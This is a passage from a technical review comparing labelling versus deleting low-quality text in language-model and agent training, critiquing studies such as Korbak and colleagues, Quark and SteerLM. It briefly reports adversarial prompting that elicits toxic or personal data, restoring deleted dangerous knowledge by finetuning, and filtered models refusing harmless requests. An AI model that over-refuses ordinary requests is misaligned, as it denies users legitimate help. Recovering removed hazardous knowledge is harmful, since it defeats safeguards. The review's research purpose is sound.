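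The gain also appeared where the amounts of training were closer. When the model reasoned in plain text without a calculator, 1,600 failures were added to 2,000 correct solutions, so the labelled model got less than twice as many updates as the filtered one. The filtered model scored 52.7, compared with 58.5 when the failures were added without labels and 59.4 when they were labelled. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that the agent researches with a search tool, the scores were 55.4 for filtering, 62.4 with unlabelled failures and 65.8 with labelled ones.

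*NAT* also measures how far wrong solutions can replace right ones in training. The researchers trained models on 500 right solutions plus a growing number of wrong ones, and measured perplexity on 100 other right solutions. Perplexity fell as they added wrong solutions, then levelled off well above the level reached with 2,500 right solutions. Apparently, models can't learn everything from wrong solutions that they learn from right ones, however many wrong ones they train on.

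### When to label and when to delete

Who wrote the bad examples seems to matter most. If a stronger model or a person wrote them, they may contain skills that the model lacks, and labelling the examples is an easy way to keep those skills in the training data. A model can learn much less from its own failures. The closest case is the Llama 2 failures, which did harm even when labelled. Luo and colleagues found a slight advantage for filtering, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion. A developer with failures from several sources could combine the methods by deleting those from weak models and labelling the rest.

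Labelling is most attractive when good examples are scarce and more are hard to get. GPT-3.5's third attempt at the mathematics problems added only 523 correct solutions to the 4,577 from the first two, so further sampling would have been a poor substitute for using the failures. But the label becomes harder to learn when bad examples far outnumber good ones. OpenChat's weights are a simple remedy, and a developer who labels a lopsided dataset should probably use something like them.

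Deleting bad examples is safer than labelling them when a fault must hardly ever occur, as with insults or damaging tool calls. Bad output a few percent of the time may be acceptable in exchange for better reasoning on school mathematics, but not for an agent that can delete files. Filtering doesn't guarantee safety either, because the model keeps what it learned before finetuning. GPT-2 finetuned on filtered text still produced something toxic for nearly a quarter of harmless prompts.

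The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and even the 2025 paper used Llama 2. A current model has already learned most of what good and bad answers share, so it probably has less to gain from labelled failures, as the shrinking lead in the agent experiments suggests. A model in pretraining has not yet learned any of this, so deleting text could harm it much more.

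## Marking or deleting low-quality text in pretraining

Experiments partly confirm that deleting text during pretraining harms a model. Labelling sentences that were offensive or contained personal data preserved more of a model's abilities than deleting whole documents. For Python code, deletion led to tidier programs than labelling did, and they worked at least as often. None of these experiments compared labelling and deleting exactly the same passages, so some of the differences may not be due to the labels.

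### Six ways to train one small network

Korbak and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained networks of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They studied three faults: toxicity, scored by a classifier; poor Python style, scored by pycodestyle; and personal data, scored by a detector that counted email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, along with names of people, places and organisations.

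Write a document $x$ as a series of sentences or lines $x^1, \dots, x^n$, and let $R(x^i)$ be the score of one of them, where higher is better. Filtering maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a document whose average score falls below the threshold $t$ contributes nothing. Conditional training maximises

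$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $c^i$ is "good" if $R(x^i)$ reaches a threshold and "bad" otherwise.

The filtered model trained repeatedly on its remaining documents until it had also reached 3.32 billion tokens. Both models used the same learning rate and batch size, so they got the same number of updates. This removes one of the main doubts about the finetuning experiments, in which the filtered model often trained for far fewer steps.

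Korbak and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary pretraining and with three other ways of using the scores. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the words in bad sentences. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's term in the objective by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how much the score matters. Advantage-weighted regression does much the same, but first subtracts the model's prediction of the score from the actual score.

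Reward weighting barely changed toxicity, probably because it was nearly the same as ordinary pretraining. The toxicity reward runs from −1 to 0, and the chosen $\beta$ was 1, so even the most offensive sentence possible got a weight of 0.37, and almost every other sentence got a weight close to 1.

### What the labels achieved

Each finished model generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt, and the scoring program used in training rated them. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering ranked second on toxicity and personal data and first on Python style. Scores for both methods were still improving when training ended.

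The labelled model was given the label "good" only once, at the start of each text. For the toxicity and personal data tasks, the researchers also prevented it from generating any more labels, although nearly every sentence in its training data had carried one. The first label apparently influenced later sentences too.

Prompts could still make the models produce low-quality text. Over ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke each model, using the most successful prompts from earlier rounds as examples. Models trained with conditional training or filtering generally resisted these prompts best on average. The worst prompt for the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model.

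On personal data, however, the worst prompt was a list of email addresses. It drew more personal data from the labelled model (0.058 detections per character) than any prompt drew from the ordinary model (0.036). Almost any text that begins with five email addresses continues with a sixth, so the prompt influenced the output more than the label did, much as "You foolish boy" did in Sennrich and colleagues' translations.

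Korbak and colleagues measured the models' abilities in several ways, starting with KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. They estimated this from the probability each small model assigned to text written by GPT-3. On this measure, filtering did worst of all the methods for personal data and for Python. Conditional training offered the best combination of low toxicity and closeness to GPT-3. On the other two tasks, no method beat conditional training on both closeness to GPT-3 and avoiding unwanted text.

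However, this measure penalises a model for doing what its developers wanted. Suppose 5% of GPT-3's samples contain a phone number or a name, and a small model has learned to make such samples a thousand times less probable. That alone adds $0.05 \times \ln 1000 \approx 0.35$ nats to the divergence, even if the model is as capable as before.

The GLUE benchmark avoids this problem, because it finetunes each model on tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

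| Training method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training scored 0.4 and 1.1 points higher than filtering. This is weak evidence of a difference, because scores varied by about 0.5 to 0.9 points between repeated finetuning runs. A network with random weights scored 53.4, and against that baseline all of these gaps look small except those of the two regression methods on toxicity. Those two models trained with batches sixteen times as large as the others, so they got a sixteenth as many updates. On personal data, where they used ordinary batches, the same methods did about as well as the rest.

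On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining, while filtering did worse. Filtering therefore did some damage to these models, but it hardly shows once they are finetuned for a specific task.

### Where deletion won

For Python, by contrast, the filtered model wrote code with the fewest style breaches. Of the models trained with feedback, only the filtered one matched the ordinarily pretrained model on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, when each model had 100 attempts per problem. The conditional model did no better than the filtered model or the models trained with either regression method.

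Korbak and colleagues note that whether a line of code breaks the style guide can depend on the lines before it, which is one likely reason for the style result. Unlike labels on single lines, a filter on whole files favours openings that make later lines easy to write well, as in the earlier example of sentences X and Y.

The HumanEval result is harder to explain, since the tests check whether a program works, not its style. Perhaps programmers who follow the style guide throughout a file also write more reliable code. If so, filtering for style would also have selected for competence, and labelling single lines would do this less effectively.

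### Documents against sentences

Besides differing in whether they deleted bad text, the two methods used different cutoffs, and the filter was applied to whole documents while the labels were applied to sentences.

| Fault | A sentence or line counted as good | The filter kept a document |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Score below 0.00056 | Average score below 0.00078 |
| Personal data | Nothing detected | Under about one detection per 3,500 characters |
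| Python style | No breaches | Under about one breach per 420 characters |

One of the paper's authors later said that the filter kept the best 25% of documents, so training made about four passes through them, and that only about the cleanest 5% of sentences were marked "good". The 5% figure probably refers to toxicity.

The labelled model therefore had a less toxic target than the filtered model. A document of 100 sentences could pass the filter with one sentence that scored 0.04, about 70 times the limit for a "good" sentence, if the others averaged 0.0003. Even with perfect training, the filtered model would have been more toxic than the labelled one, so the labelled model's lower toxicity doesn't show that labelling works better than deletion.

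The filter also deleted a lot of harmless text because the detector counted names of people, places and organisations as personal data. A news report or biography was very unlikely to pass. Labelling marked the same names sentence by sentence, and the model still learned from the surrounding text. This difference may explain much of filtering's large penalty on personal data, and a filter that removed single sentences might have avoided that penalty.

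The success of such a rare label is more informative. Only 5% of sentences were good, so the label gives as weak a training signal as it did with 50 right solutions in 1,000. But if a sentence averages 25 tokens, 3.32 billion tokens hold more than 100 million sentences, so the model saw millions of good ones. A weak signal is therefore much less of a problem in pretraining than in a short finetuning run.

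### Adding the labels late

A developer could also pretrain a model on everything without labels and correct it afterwards. Korbak and colleagues tested this by taking ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and using the feedback methods only for the rest. None of these models matched one that had labels from the start.

On personal data, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The paper describes early feedback as two to three times as effective as feedback in the last tenth, but the first and last of these scores differ by a factor of 1.8. The paper gives the length of the last stage as 300 million, 330 million and 3.3 billion tokens in different places. A tenth of the training data is 332 million tokens, so 3.3 billion must be an error.

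The gap was wider under hostile prompts. The model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds of them to reach the level that the model given labels late in training reached after one.

Korbak and colleagues take this to mean that learning good behaviour from the outset works better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. However, the models that got labels late also got fewer of them, so the experiment doesn't separate the timing of feedback from its amount. Introducing the labels also made toxicity and general ability worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which is nearly a third of the shorter run. A late run as long as the early one, with as many labelled sentences, would be a fairer test.

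Developers have since used labels to train larger models. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023) reports that Google used them for PaLM 2, and introduces open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters, further pretrained on texts with descriptive tags. Its only results are illustrative samples, and it includes no comparison with a model trained on filtered text.

### Grading text by usefulness

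In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used labels to make models more capable, whereas Korbak and colleagues had used them to suppress faults. The open language model Qwen3-30B-A3B rated each document's writing, expertise, educational value, facts and concision, then gave it an overall grade from 1 to 5. The researchers put this grade in front of the document as one of five labels, from "low" to "high".

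An accurate text can still get a low grade. The judge gave a 3 to an accurate logic exercise about living in Los Angeles, mainly because it was elementary, while it gave top marks to an explanation of how to test whether dogs are heavier than cats.

In the main test, Cui and colleagues trained two networks of 7.5 billion parameters from scratch on the same mixture of about 106 billion tokens. For one network, they added labels to the two Crane collections of mathematics and code, which made up about 22% of the training text. The average score on eight benchmarks was 43.1 without labels and 48.7 with them. Most of the gain was in mathematics and programming. Scores rose from 35.8 to 50.2 on school word problems (GSM8K) and from 42.2 to 53.9 on competition problems (MATH), but fell from 58.1 to 56.1 on one science test.

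This compares labelled with unlabelled text, with nothing deleted from either. It shows that labels can help in a model sixty times the size of Korbak and colleagues', but not that they work better than filtering.

### How much depends on the request

Anyone using the model has to choose which grade to ask for. Cui and colleagues tried the grades on the benchmarks and reported the one that did best. They gave the unlabelled model the same choice of prefixes, including no prefix, which makes the comparison fairer. But the labelled model can still gain more from the choice, because only it was trained with the five grades.

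Another experiment shows the effect of choosing. They took a model that had already seen 95 billion tokens and continued training it on the same mixture. The average again covers eight benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP both test writing short programs.

| Model and request | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 46.8 |
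| Labelled, no request | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Labelled, "low" | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Labelled, "medium-low" | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Labelled, "medium" | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Labelled, "medium-high" | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| Labelled, "high" | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

A developer asking for "high" would have got 51.7 instead of 53.1. That is still 4.9 points above the model trained without labels, so choosing the grade afterwards accounts for a small part of the gain here.

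Choosing the best grade for each benchmark accounted for much more of the gain in programming when the training data was a single collection of code. The best grade beat ordinary training by 9.2 points on HumanEval and 11.0 on MBPP, whereas asking for "high" would have gained 0.4 and 0.7. In the equivalent experiment on mathematics, asking for "high" still gained 5.5 points on GSM8K and 9.6 on MATH.

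The labelled model in the table is no better than the one trained without labels when the prompt doesn't request high-quality text, much as the theory predicts. The labels let users ask for the better part of what the model had learned, which a filtered model might write by default.

The labels also identified where a text came from, because only documents from the two Crane collections had any. The effect shows in the MBPP column, where asking for "low" raised the score by 9.4 points over no request, slightly more than asking for "high" did. The presence of a label mattered much more than the grade on that benchmark. But mathematics scores fell with "low" and rose with the better grades, so the model had clearly learned something about quality there.

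When Cui and colleagues labelled the whole mixture, a label no longer indicated a document's source. The average was about the same (53.2), but most of the gain came from GSM8K, where the score rose to 68.5. They suspect this is because the mixture included that benchmark's training questions. On the other seven benchmarks, the lead over ordinary training averaged 1.8 points, compared with 5.5 when only the Crane documents had labels. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier grades on general web text, but losing the information about the source could also have contributed.

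The label also changed the model's output in ways that have little to do with quality. On the original version of MBPP, the model scored only 21.8 when asked for "high", against 49.6 with no request. It gave functions longer, more descriptive names than the tests expected, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" instead of "find_Volume". Cui and colleagues then put the expected name in the prompt, and the MBPP scores in the table come from this revised test. The change is reasonable, since the programs mostly worked when the name was right, but the original result shows that a quality label also teaches the model other traits that good documents share.

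### Later stages, and the missing filtered run

Labels also helped when Cui and colleagues further trained a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. Training on Crane's mathematics data lowered its GSM8K score from 92.1 to 87.5 with labels and to 78.3 without, so the labels reduced the damage but did not prevent it. When the model had seen only 12 trillion tokens, the same data raised the score from 82.9 to 84.2 with labels and lowered it to 77.9 without.

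In supervised finetuning, the labels added 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. Developers had already selected those examples carefully, which left less for a label to distinguish.

In an appendix to *Introspective X Training*, Cui and colleagues tested filtering by training models on Crane's mathematics documents with only grade 5, grades 4 and 5, or grades 3 to 5. Adding the lower grades helped at every amount of compute. The model trained only on grade 5 documents started getting worse after about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations (at most 22 billion tokens for a network of this size), probably because its training repeated them too often.

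They conclude that labelling all the data is preferable to filtering. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a labelled model benefits from documents of middling quality, because every run used labels, including those on filtered data. It doesn't include a model trained on the best documents without labels, which is what a developer who filters would use. The three sets also exclude documents with grades 1 and 2, which a developer would most want to delete.

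Cost isn't a reason to prefer one method over the other either, because deleting and labelling both require scoring every document first. Developers can reuse the scores in later training runs.

### Marking only the harmful passages

A developer can also label only the bad text, as Caswell and colleagues did with machine-made translations. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a tag into the training data of SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to flag potentially harmful passages. Ordinary text has no tag, so the user doesn't have to include one in the prompt to request it.

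The model also learns to predict the tag, so the tag's probability rises when a passage is heading towards something harmful. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam chooses words that keep this probability low. If one next word made the tag 30% likely and another made it 1% likely, SafeBeam would favour the second. A model trained on filtered data lacks this signal because it has seen neither the tag nor most of the text that would be tagged.

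Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful documents. They turned a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Rewriting is meant to keep the information and remove the harm, but the excerpt in the paper omits the city and the year, which tagging the original page would have kept.

The full set of measures reduced the success rate of attacks on the model from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. The measures included filtering, rewriting, examples of refusals and the tag, so it's unclear how much the tag itself contributed. Maini and colleagues report that when a model learns such a tag only in finetuning, later finetuning on harmless data undoes the effect. Korbak and colleagues also found that labels work better when they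 are used from the start of training.

### Deleting single words

Some of the damage from filtering comes from deleting whole documents for the sake of a few lines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They wanted to keep a model from learning medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while leaving its biology intact. A small classifier decided which tokens were medical, and training then skipped them:

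$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With this method, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical words as context but never learns to write them. In a stricter version, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model doesn't read it either.

In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering made medical text as hard to predict as document filtering did, but raised the loss on biology less. This advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing to predict medical text as well as a model trained with medical tokens removed, and about one thirtieth to match a model trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtered model did little better than guessing on two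 medical exams, and one answered a health question by describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford didn't train a model with labels, but their loss masking method could provide a comparison missing from Korbak and colleagues' study. Masking the loss on "bad" sentences would use the same sentences and cutoff as the labels, and would leave the same context around the good ones. If the labelled model still performed better, the extra ability would have to come from learning to predict the bad sentences. If it didn't, its advantage over document filtering probably came from targeting individual sentences rather than whole documents.

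### Removing knowledge and changing manners

Deletion can make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it, and they checked whether filtering out medical text caused the same problem. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others normally. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

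Their explanation is that a filtered model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. As evidence, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Separating words this way doesn't work for toxicity, because insults mostly consist of words that also occur in harmless sentences. A model has to see insults to learn what makes them insulting, and labelling them lets it learn this without writing them by default.

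However, labels are a poor way to keep a model from knowing something. A model pretrained on labelled instructions for making a poison still learns them, and anyone who can request the "bad" label may be able to retrieve them. Deletion is better when the knowledge itself is dangerous, although a person with access to the weights can restore it by finetuning the model on the missing text. For the largest models, this took about 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only about 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

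## Grades of quality, and requests for more than the data shows

Asking a model trained on quality labels for better text than its training data contains rarely works. When researchers asked agents for higher scores than any in their training data, the agents mostly repeated the best behaviour in that data or did worse. The methods that do improve on the original data generate new text, score it and train again.

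### What a scale adds to good and bad

In the three-response example, conditioning on "excellent" instead of "good" raises the share of responses rated good or better from 64% to 82%. Finetuning on only the excellent responses can match this, but the developer has to train another model to use a different cutoff. A model trained on all the grades supports every cutoff without retraining.

A finer scale also increases how much the network can reduce its loss by using the label. With five equally common grades, the reduction can be up to 1.61 nats per response, more than twice the maximum for an even split in two. But each grade has fewer examples, and the top grade is often the rarest. This may be one reason Cui and colleagues' model did best on average with "medium-high" rather than "high".

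Whether a user can ask for more than the data contains depends on how the network receives the grade. If each grade has its own token, the user can't ask for more than the top grade, because a new token for a higher one would have an untrained embedding. If the grade is a number that multiplies a learned vector, as in one of Kikuchi and colleagues' length controls, the user can enter any number. A label in ordinary words can also describe a quality that no training example had.

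### Agents that take a score as an instruction

Scores as inputs come from reinforcement learning. Many agents learn to predict how much reward each action will bring, then choose the action with the highest prediction. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving the network the reward and having it output the action. For a single step, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the loss as

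$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lVert a - \pi_\theta(s, r) \rVert^2$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, $s$ the situation, $r$ the reward that followed and $\pi_\theta(s, r)$ the network's prediction of the action. To get the best action, the user sets $r$ to the maximum reward.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) did this with a small GPT-style transformer. It represents each recorded episode as a sequence with three items per step: the reward still to come, the agent's observation and its action. At run time, the developer subtracts each reward from the requested return as the agent earns it.

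Chen and colleagues compared this with filtering at three cutoffs and with imitating all the data without labels. In the table, a score of 100 equals that of a professional player in the games and an expert agent in the simulated robot tasks.

| Task | All data, labelled | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All data, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, average of eight datasets | 54.9 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
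| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Q\*bert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On the robot tasks, where data was plentiful, the best filter did about as well as labelling, but a developer could find the right cutoff only by trying each one on the task. (The paper gives the labelled robot average as 56.1, but its eight scores average 54.9.) The four games used 1% of a large collection of recorded play, and labelling clearly beat filtering on three of them.

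The game results partly reflect the amount of training. All the game models were limited to five passes. If these were passes through the filtered data, the model trained on the best 10% got about a tenth as many updates as the labelled one. Imitating all the data without labels also did better than training on any of the filtered sets on all four games, and on Q\*bert it did better than training with labels too. In Breakout, scores varied so much between the three runs that it is uncertain whether the labelled model beat unlabelled imitation.

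Another of their tasks is a better test of the theory. The agent must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later, and an episode either succeeds or fails, so the filter and the label use the same cutoff. The training data came from random walks, which succeed about 3% of the time. With 1,000 episodes, the labelled agent succeeded 71.8% of the time and the filtered one 69.9%. With 10,000 episodes, the rates were 94.6% and 95.1%. Unlabelled imitation stayed below 2%. Labelling and filtering gave nearly the same result, as the theory predicts, probably because a random walk that fails contains no skill worth learning.

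### Asking for a record score

Chen and colleagues also varied the target return. Higher targets led to higher returns on every task, and on some tasks the agent's return matched the target almost exactly. They report that in Seaquest the agent could beat the best episode in its data when they set the target above that episode's return.

The paper's figures cast doubt on the Seaquest result. The target was 1,450 points, which the paper describes as about five times the best episode in the data, so that episode scored about 290. The labelled agent averaged 1,129, but the unlabelled imitator averaged 969 without any target. Q\*bert shows the same pattern. The best recorded score was about 500 by the same calculation, and the agents averaged 2,216 with labels and 2,464 without. An agent that only copies recorded play shouldn't score three to five times as high as the best recorded episode. The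 targets and the final scores are probably on different scales, perhaps because training on these games often caps the reward for each event. On one robot task with weak data, requesting half of an expert's return worked better than requesting all of it.

An agent can do better than its data by joining parts of different episodes. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points, then used it to find short routes. The routes were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them appeared nowhere in the data. To set the target return, the researchers combined the model's predicted probability for each return with a strong preference for high returns, rather than picking an ambitious target by hand. This favours the best return whose predicted probability is high enough.

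Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that joining episodes can also work by accident. When they gave a simple return-conditioned network a target outside its data, it output the most common recorded action. In one maze, this action happened to lead to a place from which recorded episodes reached the goal. When they added episodes that made the wrong first move more common, the network failed and did no better than filtering. Decision Transformer failed even in the easier maze, because every training episode from that starting point continued past the turning.

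*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested requests above the data's range on a simulated walking robot. It compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler method whose network receives the current situation and the target together as one input. On the dataset with mostly poor episodes, RvS performed better as the target rose towards the best recorded return, then much worse beyond it, while Decision Transformer stayed at about its best level.

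But this doesn't mean Decision Transformer followed the request. Its target is a separate token, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the attention mechanism could ignore an unfamiliar one. When they merged the target with the observation to prevent this, performance fell quickly for targets above those in the data, as it did for RvS. A language model with a separate grade token may also ignore an extreme request, without harm to its output.

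To handle excessive targets, they take roughly the best 5% of episodes, relabel them with returns higher than any in the data, and train the network to produce the actions recorded in those episodes. An excessive target then leads to the best recorded behaviour. They also give high-return episodes more weight in training. Together, these changes improved average performance by 18% for RvS and 8% for Decision Transformer. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) changes the request instead, choosing the highest return that the model estimates it can reach with at least a set probability.

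### Quark and the moving top grade

If stretching the request doesn't work, a developer can improve the data and keep requesting its top grade. An early method for agents, *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), did this by shifting its target returns upward as training went on. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, developed a version for text. They started from GPT-2 and repeated three steps:

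1. The current model writes a continuation for each prompt, and a program scores it and adds it to a pool.
2. The program sorts the whole pool by score and divides it into equal groups, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own token.
3. The model trains on texts from all the quantiles, each preceded by its token.

After the first round, the model always generates new continuations with the top token. With five quantiles, this token means "among the best fifth so far". The researchers sort the pool again in every round, so the standard rises as the model improves, but the pool always contains examples of the grade requested.

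Suppose each round sorted only the newest texts, and the model then learned to reproduce the top fifth perfectly. After two rounds, it would write only texts from the best 4% of the original model's output, and after three, only texts from the best 0.8%. If the cutoff between good and bad were fixed instead, and the scoring program always gave the same text the same score, progress would stop after the first round, because every text the model wrote would then count as good.

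Training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_{t} \text{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\bigr)$$

where $r_k$ is the quantile token, $p_0$ the original model and $\beta$ is 0.05. The first term is ordinary conditional training. The second penalises next-token predictions that differ from the original model's. Its KL divergence runs from the original model to the trained one, the reverse of the usual penalty in RLHF.

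Lu and colleagues first used Quark to reduce toxicity, which they scored with Perspective API. The original GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52.0% of prompts. Quark reduced this to 3.5%, and PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method for language models, to 4.4%. Quark's text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's, with a perplexity of 12.5 instead of 14.3, measured with a larger GPT-2. Human judges also found Quark's text more fluent, but they chose each method's text as the less toxic one equally often.

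Researchers also trained GPT-2 to continue negative prompts positively, which the original model never did. Quark produced positive continuations 46.6% of the time, PPO 43.1%, and CTRL, whose labels came from pretraining, 18.9%. Even after repeated rounds of training, Quark's output followed the sentiment of the prompt slightly more often than that of the label.

See and colleagues' labels had failed to control repetition because their human-written conversations contained too few repetitive replies. Quark trains on the model's own output, which contains plenty of repetition. It raised the model's score for varied wording from 0.04 to 0.35, out of a maximum of 1. Unlikelihood training against repeated words raised the score to 0.61, and combining the two methods raised it to 0.67. Human judges also preferred the combination, rating it 3.87 overall, compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood training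 and 2.77 for Quark alone.

### What happens without the lower quantiles

Lu and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed to see which parts mattered. Two of these versions train only on the top quantile, which amounts to repeated filtering.

| Who writes the new texts | Quantiles used in training | Prompts with a toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, top token | All five | 3.5% | 12.7 |
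| Current model, top token | Top only | 1.4% | 21.9 |
| Current model, no tokens | Top only | 14.6% | 14.2 |
| Original model | All five | 18.3% | 12.5 |

When the model was trained on only the top quantile, with the top token, toxicity fell further, but the text became less fluent and much less varied, with the share of distinct word pairs dropping from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of texts. In the full method, the lower quantiles probably help prevent this, since they contain a lot of fluent, varied text that simply scored lower.

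Filtering without tokens gave worse results than the full method on both toxicity and fluency. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the tokens help. But in the version with the top token and only the top quantile, every training text had the same token, so it carried no information. The two filtered versions should have produced about the same model, and the paper doesn't explain why their toxicity rates differ by 13 points. The table supports conditioning over repeated filtering, but the size of the advantage is unclear.

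The last row shows the effect of repeated rounds. When the original model wrote all the texts, the pool never improved, and toxicity stayed about five times as high as with the full method. Text from the current model was also much more toxic when the control tokens were chosen at random than when the top one was always used. Dividing the pool into more quantiles made the top group more selective, which reduced toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent.

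### Several scales at once

A user who wants a helpful answer with no jokes can't ask for it with a single score. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) scores every response from 0 to 9 on seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, humour, creativity, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. The method has four steps.

They first trained a model to predict these scores from human ratings. They used it to score two collections of conversations, including the one that people had already rated, because rescoring evened out differences between strict and lenient raters. They then finetuned a language model on all the responses, good and bad, with the seven scores in front of each response. Finally, they generated new responses from the language model with quality set to 9, scored them with the first model, and trained the language model on them with their actual scores, so a response that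 scored 6 was labelled 6 instead of 9.

GPT-4 compared the models' answers with ChatGPT 3.5's on 80 prompts. The 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model got 104.2% of ChatGPT's score, and one built on Llama 2 13B got 102.6%. An older 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF got 94.2%. But the models had different starting points and training data. Dong and colleagues also don't report results for a model finetuned on a filtered version of the same conversations, so we can't tell how much the labels contributed.

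With seven scores to set, users can easily request a combination outside the data without noticing. Ten values for each score give ten million combinations, but the training data had only about 400,000 conversations, so most combinations never occurred. When Dong and colleagues generated their new responses, they avoided this problem by using only combinations from the training data. A user who asks for maximum humour and creativity with middling quality depends on the network to combine what it learned about each scale separately.

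Later work found that SteerLM doesn't always produce what the user requests. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method doesn't explicitly enforce the requested scores. In its revised version, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and Bayes' rule and a scoring model are used to calculate how probable each response should be given the request. The model is then trained towards those probabilities. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own modified implementation of SteerLM moved far from the starting model and had a very large perplexity. The modifications may be more responsible for this than SteerLM itself, but the result shows that conditional training without a KL penalty can move a model far from where it started.

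### Second rounds and guidance

Suppose the model conditioned on "good" in the three-response example writes 10,000 new responses, raters label these, and a new model trains on them. Bayes' rule now starts from the improved probabilities and multiplies each by the chance of a good rating a second time. With $g(y)$ for that chance, the result after $n$ rounds is

$$p_n(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, g(y)^n$$

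After two rounds, 76% of responses are good, and repeated filtered SFT gives the same result. If the developer keeps the first 10,000 responses and trains on both sets together, as Quark does with its pool, only 71% are good after the second round.

Guidance can give the same distribution as the second round without retraining. It compares the labelled model's probabilities with the unlabelled ones and exaggerates the difference:

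$$p_w(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x, \text{good}) \left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{good})}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{w}$$

Ordinary conditioning has strength $w = 0$. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is $g(y)$ divided by a constant, so guidance of strength $w$ gives $p(y \mid x)\, g(y)^{1+w}$, and strength one matches two rounds. Reinforcement learning with the log probability of a good rating as the reward is equivalent when the penalty coefficient is $\beta = 1/(1+w)$. Guidance therefore gives a conditional model an adjustable strength, which ordinary conditional training lacks.

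However, a language model can't apply this formula to whole responses, because there are far too many to list. It has to apply the formula to each next token and rescale the probabilities at every step. This gives a different result:

| Method | A | B | C | Good |
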